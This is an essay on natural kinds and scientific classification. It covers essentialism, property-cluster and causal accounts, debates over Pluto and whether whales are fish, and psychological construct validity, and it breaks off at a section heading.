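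Doctors have practical reasons to care about the mechanism. They long regarded neuromyelitis optica, which attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord, as a form of multiple sclerosis. In 2004 researchers identified an antibody that most people with neuromyelitis optica have and people with multiple sclerosis generally lack. Interferon beta, a standard drug for multiple sclerosis, can make neuromyelitis optica worse. Although the two groups of patients had seemed alike in their symptoms, doctors could not safely apply findings about treatment in one group to the other.

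The boundaries between mechanisms are not always clear, however. The philosopher Carl Craver has argued that they depend partly on the describer's interests. In relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, the body repairs some of the lost myelin between attacks, and the symptoms partly recede. In the primary-progressive form, on de Canson's account, this repair never happens. The two forms therefore count as one disease if we describe the mechanism in outline, but as two if we describe it in detail. De Canson accepts that the choice depends on practical purposes, but she points out that no level of detail would reveal a single mechanism shared only by multiple sclerosis and heart disease.

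That seems enough for anyone who wants to make predictions, because they can settle separately for each finding whether to count one disease or two. A drug that reduces relapses may do nothing for patients who never relapse, whereas plaques show up on the scans of both groups.

The elements are a worse problem for Boyd. A gold atom has 79 protons, but they are not parts of a process that corrects deviations from the properties of gold. If we broadened "mechanism" to cover anything that explains why properties occur together, the claim that every kind has a mechanism would add little to premise 3, which is that something common to the cases makes them alike in further respects.

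### Kinds with no mechanism, and kinds with no single cluster

Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) argue in *Scientific kinds* that Boyd's account leaves out categories that scientists use successfully and includes groupings that they reject.

The first example is bacteria. Under the species concept most popular among microbiologists at the time, a researcher first built a family tree from a stable genetic marker, then tested how well the DNA of two strains bound together, and finally compared as many observable traits as she could. Strains with about 70% similarity in the DNA test normally counted as one species. The procedure was meant to produce stable categories that any laboratory could identify, without reference to any mechanism.

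But Ereshefsky and Reydon also report that microbiologists settled on 70% because that is roughly where similarity in DNA and similarity in observable traits coincide. The threshold thus picks out groups in which DNA is evidence about traits, as one would expect of a property cluster. The example shows that scientists can identify a cluster without knowing or caring what maintains it. As Ereshefsky and Reydon say, it doesn't show that nothing maintains the cluster.

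Categories based on function raise a different difficulty, because their members share a role but may have little else in common. Spiders, sharks and wolves are all predators, but they catch prey by such different means that they share no interesting cluster of bodily properties. An ecologist can generalize from one predator to another mostly about the effects of eating prey, for example that prey often become more numerous when the predator disappears, but she can't infer what a spider's jaws are like from a shark's. Molecular biologists likewise identify a gene partly by what it helps to produce, though one stretch of DNA can contribute to several products and several separate stretches can contribute to one.

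Ereshefsky and Reydon also mention kinds whose members differ in regular ways, such as mallards, of which only the drakes have green heads, and slime moulds, which spend part of their lives as separate amoebas and part as a single slug-like body. Boyd suggested that the cluster could include conditional properties, such as having a certain trait if male and in the first moult. Magnus replied that no biological process corresponds to what a female duck would look like if she were male.

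This objection works against Boyd's wording, but an ornithologist can avoid the odd conditional by making one prediction for drakes and another for females. Drakes and females develop from largely the same inherited material, so it is not surprising that one species supports both predictions. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, revise the cluster account in a way that suits such cases. They replace the steady state with a path of development, to which a system tends to return after a disturbance. A caterpillar and a butterfly, for example, are stages on one path even though they look very different.

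The groupings that Boyd's account wrongly includes also come from biology. If two unconnected lineages evolved organisms with the same traits, they would be one species according to the property cluster. Taxonomists would count two, because they want to record the branches of the tree of life. A more ordinary conflict of the same kind arises whenever a population has just split off from its parent species and still looks like it. Boyd can partly answer the objection in this second case, because interbreeding is one of the processes that keep a species uniform, and it stops when the populations separate.

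The disagreement is about what classification is for. Boyd thought it a truism that natural kinds serve inference, and Ereshefsky and Reydon deny it. They would judge a classification by whether its method serves its own aim, whether its principles can be tested empirically, and whether it does better than its rivals. If they are right, premise 2 does not apply to every scientific category, just as it does not apply to shoes under $100. A taxonomist who only records where a lineage branched makes no claim about how alike the organisms on the branch are. But if she uses what she knows about one organism to predict what another is like, she needs some justification, which their common ancestry may provide.

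### Stability without a mechanism

Slater keeps Boyd's clusters but drops the requirement that a mechanism produce them, because he considers a mechanism neither sufficient nor necessary for reliable prediction. He explains why it isn't sufficient with the example of the thermostat in his guest room. A thermostat is clearly a homeostatic mechanism, but if faulty wiring keeps switching it off, the room won't stay at a comfortable temperature. He could build a robot to switch it back on, but the robot would have to be reliable too. Knowing that some mechanism produces a cluster is therefore not enough to know that the cluster will last.

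Boyd's account also faces a regress, which Craver noticed. On this account, the liver cells in two people are of one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains their properties. But each person has their own mechanism, which raises the question of what makes the two mechanisms the same kind. If the answer is a further mechanism, the question arises again. Slater allows that the series may sometimes end in something with an essence, but he sees no reason to think it always does in biology.

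A mechanism may not be necessary even for the most uniform kinds in nature. Every up quark has the same charge and spin, and physicists know of no process that keeps these properties together. It may simply be a basic law that they go together.

On Slater's account, a natural kind is a stable property cluster. Some of the properties reliably indicate the others, and would still do so under the conditions that matter to the relevant science. A good record so far is not enough, because it may be luck, as when a fair roulette wheel comes up red fifty times in a row.

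Multiple sclerosis suits this account. The French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot gave the classic description of the disease in 1868, connecting a group of symptoms with plaques in the brain and spinal cord. Doctors could recognise it and say something about its likely course for generations before anybody understood the immune system's role. The mechanism was there all along, so Charcot's success shows only that a doctor can rely on a cluster without knowing its cause.

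Relying on a stable property cluster with no known cause is riskier in new conditions, because an investigator has little idea where its stability ends. A naturalist who expected every moa to die before fifty would have been wrong about a bird hatched overseas, and only someone who knew that a virus was causing the early deaths could have warned her.

Slater denies that something must always bind the properties of a kind together. This is consistent with premise 3, which was meant to rule out coincidence, because Slater rules it out too. A law that holds for every up quark is something up quarks have in common, and it is why a measurement on some of them is evidence about the others. The members of a stable cluster may share only a law like this, or only an unknown rate like the one that linked the gardener's seeds.

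### Nodes in a causal network

*Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) groups Boyd's theory with Khalidi's, in which kinds are nodes in causal networks.

The chapter contrasts both with less metaphysical accounts such as Slater's. One can picture the network as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Few arrows that matter to a chemist lead from weighing one kilogram, but many lead from having 79 protons, by way of the electrons, to gold's colour, hardness and resistance to acids. A kind corresponds to a point like having 79 protons, from which the same further properties follow in case after case.

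De Canson calls this the simple causal view, because it requires a central property that causes the others but doesn't specify how it does so. The elements are therefore no longer a problem. Nothing has to correct deviations in a gold atom, as long as its nuclear charge has the same effects as in every other gold atom.

However, two patients can share a cause in their past and still have different diseases. Smoking may give one person lung cancer and another coronary heart disease. De Canson counts these as different diseases because their underlying causes differ. Lung cells divide without control in the first, and too little blood flows through the heart's arteries in the second. A surgeon who knows only that both patients smoked can't infer that a treatment for one will work for the other.

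Her example of iron shows that the same condition can have many effects in one patient and none in another. People often have slightly low iron and feel well. In iron-deficiency anaemia, the shortage reduces haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The tissues then get too little oxygen, which makes the patient tired, dizzy and short of breath. A blood transfusion can relieve the lack of oxygen. Someone told only that a patient's iron is slightly low can infer almost none of this.

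Species are harder to place in the network. No single property inside a robin causes the rest, and genomes vary from robin to robin. The central point would have to be a relation, such as belonging to a certain breeding population or having certain ancestors. It is also unclear how many further effects are enough to make a kind. Perhaps there is no threshold, and categories are kinds to a greater or lesser degree, as Towry suspected when he attacked Mill.

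### Common descent

Paul Griffiths, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1999 that species do have essences, but historical ones. On this view, a bird is a robin because of its place in a line of descent, and nothing outside that line could be a robin, whatever it looked like. Michael Dummett had made the same point about people, writing that creatures exactly like men that grew from dragons' teeth would not be men, because they would not be children of Adam.

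Descent can explain why members of a group share traits, as well as settle who belongs, because offspring inherit their parents' traits. De Canson describes a related account by Ruth Millikan, using horses as the example. Horses tend to have four legs and three gaits, eat plants and live in complicated social groups because each descends from other horses in a way that passes on such traits. Horses inherit traits that zoologists haven't studied as well as those they have, so a vet who finds an unfamiliar enzyme in a few horses has some reason to expect it in others.

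The same reasoning applies across species. A bat's wing and a human arm have much the same arrangement of bones because bats and humans inherited it from a common ancestor. A fly's wing does the same job as a bat's but has no bones, so their shared function is not a good reason to infer a shared structure. Males and females can also differ in regular ways and still belong to the same historical kind, because they have the same ancestors.

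Ancestry is a fallible guide to an organism's traits because traits change. Some populations of the Mexican tetra, a freshwater fish, have lost their eyes after living in dark caves for a long time, while their relatives in the rivers outside can see. A biologist who infers from one population to another has to ask how long ago they separated and how quickly the trait tends to change. She is then relying on inheritance as a causal process, which Boyd would count as one of his mechanisms. Griffiths and Boyd differ mainly over cases in which likeness and ancestry conflict, and those cases matter more to a taxonomist than to someone predicting how the next robin will behave.

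An atom's history does not determine which element it belongs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a nucleus of neptunium-239, which becomes plutonium when one of its neutrons turns into a proton, although its past has not changed. From then on it behaves like any other plutonium nucleus of the same mass, and a chemist need not ask where it came from. A historical account does not fit multiple sclerosis either, because patients do not catch it from one another. But the virus in each measles patient descends from earlier measles viruses, which is a large part of why cases of measles are so alike.

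### Games

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known argument that the members of a category need have nothing in common. He asked readers to look at the things we call games instead of assuming that they must share something. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it has nobody to beat. Patience has rules but no opponent, and ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but needs no skill. Wittgenstein compared the likenesses among games to those in a family, where some members have the same build, others the same eyes and others the same walk. He also compared a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, not because one fibre runs through its whole length.

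He was right that a category can be useful without a property that all its members have, but such a category may not support induction. Suppose that each thing in a row has four properties and shares three of them with the next, so that the first has *abcd*, the second *bcde* and the third *cdef*. The first thing and the fifth then have nothing in common. In a row of a hundred, no property belongs to more than four things, so someone who knows only that a thing comes from this row can predict almost nothing about it.

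Another group has seven members. One has all six of the properties being considered, and each of the others lacks a different one. Again, no property belongs to every member. But each property belongs to six of the seven, so someone who knows only that a thing is a member can be about 86% confident that it has any given property. Any two members share at least four properties.

A property cluster is like the group of seven. Boyd acknowledged the resemblance to Wittgenstein's idea. In a passage that Slater quotes, he compared his kinds to the clusters of "ordinary-language philosophers" and said that his differ because their unity is mainly causal. He can therefore answer Wittgenstein for categories such as "robin" and "multiple sclerosis", whose members can lack any one of the properties and still have a common basis. This answer doesn't cover the long row, but Boyd doesn't need one there,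 because nobody should expect a finding about one end of the row to hold at the other.

"Game" probably lies between the two. A person who hears that some foreign pastime is a game may guess that it has rules and that people enjoy it, but neither guess is very reliable. Mathematicians who wanted general results defined a category of their own. In game theory, a game is defined by its players, the choices open to them and what each player gets from every combination of choices. By this definition, a price war between airlines is a game, but ring-a-ring-a-roses as children play it hardly is. The theorems apply to new cases because they follow from the definition.

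The comparison with a family also helps Wittgenstein less than it seems to. The philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum pointed out in 1965 that the members of a family are related by descent, and don't just look alike. A doctor who finds an inherited disease in one brother has reason to test the other, but not a stranger who happens to have the same eyes and walk.

None of this refutes Wittgenstein's claim that people can understand and use a word even if no property is common to everything it applies to, because that claim is about meaning and premise 3 is about inference.

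The accounts also differ in what they explain best and in where they have most difficulty.

| Account | What members share | What it explains | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | A hidden structure that all members have and nothing else has | Why samples of an element behave alike in chemical tests | Species, in which no gene or trait belongs to all members and only to them |
| Homeostatic cluster | Properties that tend to occur together, and a process that maintains them | Why robins, or patients with multiple sclerosis, are alike in spite of exceptions | Elements and elementary particles, which have no such process |
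| Stable cluster | Properties that are reliable signs of one another | Why doctors could predict the course of a disease before they knew its mechanism | New conditions, in which a cluster with no known cause may break up |
| Causal node | A central property with the same further effects in each case | Why so much follows from nuclear charge, or from the process behind a disease | Species, which have no single central property inside their members |
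| Common descent | Ancestors from whom the members inherit their traits | Why organisms are alike even in traits that nobody has examined | Elements, whose history makes no difference to their behaviour |
| Family resemblance | Overlapping likenesses and no single common property | How people can use the word "game" without a definition | Any prediction from one member to a distant one |

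## Use: when a purpose justifies a category

Essences, property clusters and common ancestors are all meant to explain why the members of a category are alike. On another view, scientists can do without such an explanation, because a classification is a tool and only what people can do with it justifies it. This view is attractive because resemblance alone cannot settle which cases belong together, and the classifier's purpose is an obvious candidate for what does.

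A category that is good for one purpose may be useless for another. One purpose is retrieval. In the eighteenth century Carl Linnaeus sorted flowering plants mainly by the number and arrangement of their stamens and pistils, the male and female parts of the flower, so anyone who could count these parts could look up an unfamiliar plant. His group with five stamens and one pistil contained the potato, the coffee bush, the grapevine and the primrose. Mill complained that botanists could say hardly anything that was true of all the plants in such a group. The nightshade family, to which the potato belongs, is much better for prediction. Many of its members are poisonous, so a traveller who recognises an unfamiliar plant as a nightshade has a good reason not to eat its berries.

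Explanation and intervention often require finer categories. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, gives the example of mosquitoes. Only some species, all in the genus *Anopheles*, can transmit malaria. Epidemiologists need to distinguish these species to explain how the disease spreads, as does a health ministry deciding which breeding sites to treat. A camper who only wants to avoid bites can treat all mosquitoes alike.

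Courts use categories to decide what people owe or may do. *Cutting the World at Its Joints* (Najafi and Burnett, 2007) discusses an 1818 New York trial over whether a whale was legally a fish. A merchant had refused to pay an inspection fee that the law imposed on fish oil. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided against the merchant anyway. The jurors had to work out what the legislature had meant by "fish oil", which they could do without predicting anything about whales. The legislature could also exempt whale oil by rewriting the law, which would not change the anatomy of whales.

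### Mill's standard and Whewell's

For Mill, the best scientific grouping of things is the one that allows the greatest number of general statements about them, and the most important ones. Whether a plant is a tree, a shrub or a herb is easy to see, but little else follows from it. Whether a seedling has one seed leaf or two is a fairly good guide to the veins of the leaves, the number of petals and the structure of the stem, even though it seems a minor detail. Mill advised classifying by causes where possible, because so much follows from them. Since causes are often hidden, a classifier also needs outward marks. Zoologists may group animals by their internal structure, for example, but they still need a way to identify an animal's species without killing it.

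Mill thought the importance of a property in classification depends on the purpose. A farmer divides plants into crops and weeds, and a geologist sorts fossils by the age of the rock, not by the families of living animals they resemble. When people study things without a particular purpose, Mill thought the most important properties were those that do most to make the members of a group like one another and unlike everything else.

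Importance is essential to Mill's standard, because counting general statements fails for the same reason as counting shared properties. If contrived descriptions are allowed, one can make endless statements about any group. A botanist who applies the standard must therefore already have some idea of which statements matter.

William Whewell, a contemporary of Mill's, proposed a different test. According to Ward's *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds*, he considered an arrangement natural if different sets of characters lead to the same groups. He cited the botanist Augustin de Candolle, who had argued that plants fall into the same main groups whether one compares their organs of nutrition or of reproduction. In 1825 Whewell travelled to Germany to study two rival schools of mineralogy, one that classified minerals by their external properties and one that classified them by their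 chemistry. He declined to choose between them, and held that either classification would gain remarkable support if it led to the other.

Suppose one botanist sorts 200 plants into two equal groups by their leaves, and another sorts them into two equal groups by their flowers. If leaves and flowers were unrelated, each leaf group would split about evenly between the two flower groups. If the two sortings match for 190 plants, the leaves predict the flowers 95% of the time. A match that close is very unlikely to be chance, and whatever connects leaves with flowers may well affect the roots too, which neither botanist has examined. Jade fails Whewell's test because sorting stones by appearance puts jadeite and nephrite together, but sorting them by chemistry separates them.

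Whewell's test also requires someone to choose the characters. The French botanist Michel Adanson had proposed building many classifications, each based on a single character, and keeping the groups that appeared most often. Whewell objected that there are infinitely many resemblances, so a classifier has to start from significant ones.

The two standards have the same aim, since Whewell also thought that people classify things to make true general statements about them. But a category can meet only one of the standards. The category "poisonous mushrooms" supports one very important statement, but the species differ in shape, colour and even the poison they contain, so no other set of characters picks out the same group. Two species of snail might differ reliably in both their shells and their internal organs without anyone having a use for the distinction.

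Mill and Whewell also disagreed about how uniform a group must be. Whewell thought that a typical example fixes a natural group better than a definition does, because the rose family includes plants that lack some of the usual characters of roses. *Mill on kinds and types* contrasts this with Mill's view that generalising about a class requires properties shared by all and only its members. In practice, though, the two were fairly close on what matters for inference. Mill was willing to include a plant that lacked one or two of a family's characters, because a plant that shared most of the family's known properties would probably share its undiscovered ones.

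Even a system made for retrieval may pick out some real groups. *Whewell on Natural Classification* (2006) quotes Whewell's remark that no class can be "absolutely artificial", because nobody could assert anything about such a class. For example, Linnaeus's class of plants with four long stamens and two short ones matches the mustard family almost exactly.

### Lilies and onions

Different purposes may call for different groups, and John Dupré thinks no one grouping is the true one. His position, which he calls promiscuous realism, is that there are countless ways of sorting the world into kinds, and that many of them are equally legitimate and equally real.

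The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses lilies to show how different purposes can justify different categories. Botanists traditionally put onions and garlic in the lily family because of the structure of their flowers. A cook groups onions with garlic for their flavour, which comes from sulphur compounds, and has no use for a category that includes ornamental lilies. A florist sells calla and canna lilies as lilies because of their showy flowers, though botanists place them in other families. The likenesses that cooks and florists rely on are as real as the botanist's, and would exist even if nobody cared about them. Botanists have since moved onions and garlic to the amaryllis family on DNA evidence, which gave cooks no reason to change how they group them.

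Conventionalists hold that people make the divisions between kinds rather than discover them. Weak conventionalists allow that natural divisions may exist but think our classifications probably miss them, while strong conventionalists deny that any exist. A strong conventionalist can agree with Dupré that botanists' classifications have no privilege over cooks', but Dupré's reason is that there are many real divisions, not that there are none.

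Daffodil bulbs are a good test of strong conventionalism. They look much like onions, and people have fallen ill after eating them by mistake. A community could agree to call them onions, but this would not make them safe to eat. Conventionalism does better with social facts, some of which depend on what people believe. For example, a belief that there will be a run on a bank can cause one. But even then, anyone can check whether the run took place.

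Other critics think Dupré allows too many categories. Some essentialists hold that natural kinds form a single hierarchy, which leaves no room for a cook's category that cuts across the botanist's. The philosopher George Reisch objected that promiscuous realism would make creationists' classifications of organisms as legitimate as biologists'. Magnus replies that Dupré can reject the creationists' categories because they do not help anyone to predict or explain anything about organisms. Having several classifications also does not make the world incoherent, since a plant can be both a Brussels sprout and a member of *Brassica oleracea*, the species that also includes broccoli. A defender of one best taxonomy might answer that chemistry is more basic because it explains why onions taste as they do, but even if it is, that gives a cook no reason to sort vegetables by their molecules.

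Magnus's account is more restrictive than Dupré's. To be a natural kind for a particular domain of enquiry, a category must meet two conditions. A classification that includes the category must allow scientists to predict and explain things in that domain successfully, and they could not have had that success without the category. The second condition rules out categories that scientists merely happen to use. Marine biologists who filmed bone-eating worms reported that one of their cameras was a Canon Powershot G9. "Canon Powershot G9" is not a natural kind for marine biology, because another camera would have done as well.

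Baking, however, may have natural kinds. Magnus takes his example from the American television cook Alton Brown, who sorts baked goods by mixing method. Muffins, pancakes and waffles belong together because they rise when baking soda reacts with acid. Scones and American biscuits form another group because they rise when small pieces of fat melt in the oven. Brown says he made lousy cheesecake until he realised it is a custard pie and began treating it as one. The categories are meant only to help people bake well, but whether they do depends on what happens in the oven.

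Magnus's second condition is stricter than inference requires. If two classifications predicted the behaviour of dough equally well, a baker could rely on either, even though neither would be indispensable.

### How many planets?

In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Many people objected to losing one of the nine planets they had learned at school, while one reporter described the decision as a victory for scientific reasoning. Magnus uses the case to ask how much Pluto's classification depended on facts about the world and how much on the astronomers' choices.

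According to the definition, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. These conditions reflect different interests. The first excludes moons such as Ganymede, which is larger than Mercury. The second matters for geology, because interesting geological processes begin roughly at the point where bodies change from lumpy to round. The third matters for explaining how the solar system developed, because a dominant body absorbs smaller ones, flings them away, captures them as moons or holds them in particular orbits. Magnus thinks anything able to do this would be round anyway, and that the definition mentions roundness separately for political reasons.

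Astronomers had faced a similar problem before. After Ceres was discovered in 1801, some people called it a planet, but observers then found hundreds of other bodies in the same region, and Ceres came to be classed as an asteroid. Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930 while searching for a large planet, but later estimates of its mass kept shrinking. From 1992, astronomers found many more bodies in Pluto's region, the Kuiper Belt, including Eris, which is 27% more massive than Pluto.

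The astronomer David Weintraub objected that the third condition might exclude Jupiter, which shares its orbit with thousands of asteroids called Trojans. Magnus replies that the combined gravity of Jupiter and the Sun keeps these asteroids around two points, 60 degrees ahead of Jupiter and 60 degrees behind it, so their position is evidence that Jupiter dominates its orbit. Neptune also meets the condition, even though Pluto crosses its path. Neptune's gravity keeps Pluto circling the Sun twice for every three times Neptune does, so the two never collide.

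Mike Brown, who co-discovered Eris, argued that anyone starting from scratch would put the four giant planets in one category and the four rocky ones in another. These categories are useful for studying what planets are made of. But Mars, a rocky planet, and Neptune, a giant, both have Trojans for the same reason, and an astronomer with only Brown's two categories would have trouble expressing this.

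There are eight planets if a planet must dominate its orbit, but more than a dozen if it only has to be round, including Ceres, Eris and Pluto. Magnus argues that no scientifically workable definition gives nine. Astronomers had a real choice between the shorter and longer lists, and the precedent of Ceres favoured the shorter. A teacher might still want children to know the nine names in older books, but that purpose concerns the books and gives astronomers no reason to group those nine bodies together.

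### Whales, dolphins and "fish"

In *Are Whales Fish?*, Dupré argues that science never discovered that whales are not fish, because "fish" is an everyday word that doesn't name a coherent biological group. The usual definitions have exceptions. Some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the water, and one lungfish gets only about a tenth of its oxygen through its gills. Descent doesn't separate whales from fish neatly either. A salmon is more closely related to a cow than to a shark, so any complete branch of the tree of life that contains both salmon and sharks also contains whales, cows and people. Dupré accepts that whales are not fish now, since educated speakers refuse to call them that. But he thinks schools could have taught children that whales are mammalian fish, with no loss of biological knowledge.

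The same example was at the centre of a long dispute among bloggers interested in rationality. In *The Categories Were Made for Man* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined King Solomon with one ministry for water creatures and another for land animals. Whales belong with the first, because catching them takes ships and sailors, and a biologist who told Solomon to set up a ministry of mammals would be advising him badly. *Whales are queering the fish-mammal binary* summarises Alexander as saying that calling a whale a fish isn't wrong if your concern is where to hunt it. Alexander also thought that social reasons could justify a category. He argued that accepting transgender people's own account of their gender contradicts no fact and does them a great deal of good.

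In his reply, *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), Zack Davis agreed that the sailors' category was legitimate, but he based this on the animals' shared properties. Dolphins and fish have come to resemble each other because both live in water, so someone who hears that dolphins live in water can predict that they have fins and a streamlined shape. Someone who predicts that dolphins lay eggs, as about 97% of fish species do, will be wrong. Dolphins therefore cluster with fish in some properties and with mammals in others. Davis thought people's purposes could determine which properties they want to predict, but not directly where the boundary goes. In his analogy, a political map may leave out all mountains, but it would be a mistake to leave Everest off a map of mountains because one's sister died climbing it.

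Davis used a numerical example to argue that where a person draws a category's boundary affects whether she can predict correctly. Suppose there are two equally large groups of objects, one with measurements close to (1, 2, 3) and the other with measurements close to (2, 4, 6), and someone decides to use one name for both. She then meets an object whose first measurement is 2. The averages for her new category would lead her to predict 3 for the second measurement and 4.5 for the third, but the true values are close to 4 and 6. She can get these right by remembering that objects with a first measurement of 2 tend to have 4 and 6 as well, but then she is still using the old category without naming it.

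Changing a category can also make it less informative to others. In another of Davis's examples, a third of all jobs have high pay and an impressive title, and the rest have neither. Anyone who knows a job's title can therefore tell whether it is well paid, which amounts to 0.92 bits of information. If employers give impressive titles to half the badly paid jobs, only half the jobs with such titles are well paid, and the information falls to 0.25 bits. The change may please employees, but job-seekers can learn much less about pay from a title.

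In a 2021 sequel, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, Davis argued that once people have decided what to predict, the data determine the best boundary. He thought that anyone who prefers a worse one probably wants to mislead others or avoid an unpleasant truth. A reader objected that a speaker who explains the boundary openly deceives no one, because listeners can allow for it. This seems right, though an openly explained category may still be less informative than another.

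Purposes also affect the boundary through the cost of mistakes. Suppose a forager values a good mushroom at 1 and counts eating a deadly one as a loss of 1,000. If the probability that a mushroom is deadly is p, eating it is worthwhile only if

1 − p > 1,000p,

which means that p must be below 1/1,001. Her category "safe to eat" should therefore exclude a mushroom that is 99% likely to be harmless. Davis can accept this, because she is still judging the category by how well it guides her among actual mushrooms. What he rules out is moving the boundary because she would like a particular mushroom to be safe.

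His argument applies to words as tools for prediction. It doesn't settle whether a merchant should pay a fee on whale oil or how people should address one another, because those questions are also about fairness and kindness. Alexander's case is strongest on such questions, and weaker if someone then uses the category to make predictions that the social reasons don't support.

Also in 2021, Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, argued that "fish" naturally means all the "swimmy creatures", including dolphins. Davis answered in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*. In response, Soares defended the joking style of his argument, said that it was not a veiled comment on gender, and rejected the idea that descent is the one true way to organise living things.

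*Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, a later post by Davis, addresses the objection that only professional biologists care about relatedness, while everyone can see that dolphins look like fish. One reply is that living in water makes animals alike mainly in traits that affect life in water, such as shape, whereas common descent, which dolphins share with horses, can also make animals alike in traits that nobody has checked. A sailor may never need to know about those traits, but a vet treating a sick dolphin would do better to start from what she knows about other mammals than about tuna.

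### Choosing a question and finding the answer

Vets who treat cats need a category of dangerous lilies. True lilies and daylilies can destroy a cat's kidneys, while a calla lily usually only irritates its mouth. The florist's category is too wide because it includes calla lilies, and the botanist's lily family doesn't work either because it leaves out daylilies. The vet's category meets Mill's standard, since it supports a statement that matters a great deal to cat owners. Vets group these plants by kidney damage because of their purpose, but that purpose doesn't affect which plants cause the damage.

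Whewell's standard matters when a breeder produces a new lily that no cat has eaten. Vets don't know for certain which chemical does the damage, so they can't test the plant for it. But if the plant is a hybrid of true lilies, a vet has good reason to treat it as dangerous, because botanists group true lilies together by their flowers, bulbs and descent, and the known cases of poisoning fit the same group. A list of plants that have already poisoned cats would work just as well for those plants, but she couldn't use it to judge the new one unless something like this connected them.

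## Validity: how scientists test, split and merge categories

A vet who expects a new hybrid lily to be dangerous may be wrong, and so may a doctor who expects the next patient with a diagnosis to respond to the usual drug. Scientists can check such expectations before much depends on them. The results can lead them to split one category into several, as mineralogists did with jade, or to merge two into one. Psychologists have written a great deal about methods for such checks, probably because they can't directly observe most of what their categories describe.

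### Jingle and jangle

People commit the jingle fallacy when they assume that things with the same name are the same kind of thing. Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927) traces the term to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who used it in 1904 and credited it to a Professor Aikins. Thorndike's example was "college student", which covers full-time and part-time students, residents and people on extension courses, beginners and graduates. Because they share a name, a reader can easily apply a finding about one group to another. Jade traders made the same mistake when they assumed that all jade was a single mineral.

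Kelley added the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two names must refer to two different things. His example was "intelligence" and "achievement". Schools tested pupils separately for the two, and some educators divided a pupil's achievement age by his mental age to see whether he was working up to his ability. Kelley estimated that at least 90% of what the two sets of tests measured was the same. He considered it absurd to sort all the pupils in a grade by the difference between the two.

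A small calculation supports him. Suppose that pupils' true intelligence and true achievement correlate at 0.95, which means they share about 90% of their variance. Suppose also that each test's scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.9 reflects real differences between pupils and 0.1 is random error. The real differences between a pupil's two scores then have a variance of

2 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.09,

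while the errors on the two tests add 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Only 0.09 out of 0.29, or 31%, of the variance in the gap between the scores is real. A teacher who ranked her class by that gap would mostly be ranking luck. Kelley made an exception for very large gaps, but he advised treating an observed quotient of 140 as a true one of perhaps 110 to 120.

Psychologists still make both mistakes. Questionnaires and laboratory tasks that are supposed to measure self-control correlate at only about 0.1, so a result from one is a poor guide to the other. This jingle leads researchers to apply findings too widely. "Grit", a name that psychologists introduced in 2007 for perseverance and lasting interest in a goal, may be a jangle. Marcus Credé and colleagues combined the existing studies in 2017 and found that grit correlated at 0.84 with conscientiousness, a much older concept. People who study grit may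 therefore waste time rediscovering what others already know about conscientiousness.

### Construct validity

If a test is meant to predict something definite, such as next year's sales, a researcher can check its predictions against the actual sales. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered what to do when no such outcome can serve as a standard. They used "construct" for an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that psychologists suppose people have and expect to affect their test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named for. Khalidi treats it as one science's version of the general aim of making categories correspond to kinds.

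In their main example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms needs nothing more than this correlation. But if a psychologist says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. The scores should also correlate with tension outside the classroom if the test measures anxiety, and with career aims if it measures ambition.

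Cronbach and Meehl imagine further studies to settle whether anxiety or ambition better explains the test scores. In these studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They hardly correlate at all with social class, vocational aims or values. Together these results make anxiety a much better explanation than ambition, though no single correlation would have done so.

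Which explanation is right matters in practice to a counsellor, because she often has to predict how someone will behave in a situation that nobody has studied with this test. Cronbach and Meehl point out that she can do this only by drawing on what psychologists know about anxiety in general.

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske named the two sorts of evidence in such examples. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same thing, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different things. They recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. Suppose a psychologist measures anxiety and anger, each by questionnaire and by friends' ratings. She would hope for a correlation of, say, 0.55 between the two measures of anxiety and only 0.25 between the two questionnaires. If the correlations were reversed, the questionnaires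 would probably be measuring how readily people tick high numbers on forms. In such a study, a jingle appears as weak agreement between measures that share a name, and a jangle as strong agreement between measures with different names.

These methods require judgement, because when two tests of supposedly the same thing disagree, the fault may be in either test or in the psychologist's idea of the thing. A very high correlation can also be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl mention a scale of attitudes to the church on which members scored differently from people who never went. No difference at all would have counted heavily against the scale, but so would a perfect match with attendance, because some people go to church without liking it.

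People can eventually come to trust a good measure more than the standard they first used to judge it. They first accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. It then proved more consistent than that sense, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists later explained why heat makes mercury expand. Now nobody rejects a thermometer because a room feels warmer than it indicates. Cronbach and Meehl thought that intelligence tests had overtaken teachers' judgements in the same way, so if three teachers call a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, the teachers have to explain the discrepancy. This conclusion seems premature, because psychologists had no theory of intelligence comparable to the physicists' theory of heat.

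Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Whether the attribute must exist

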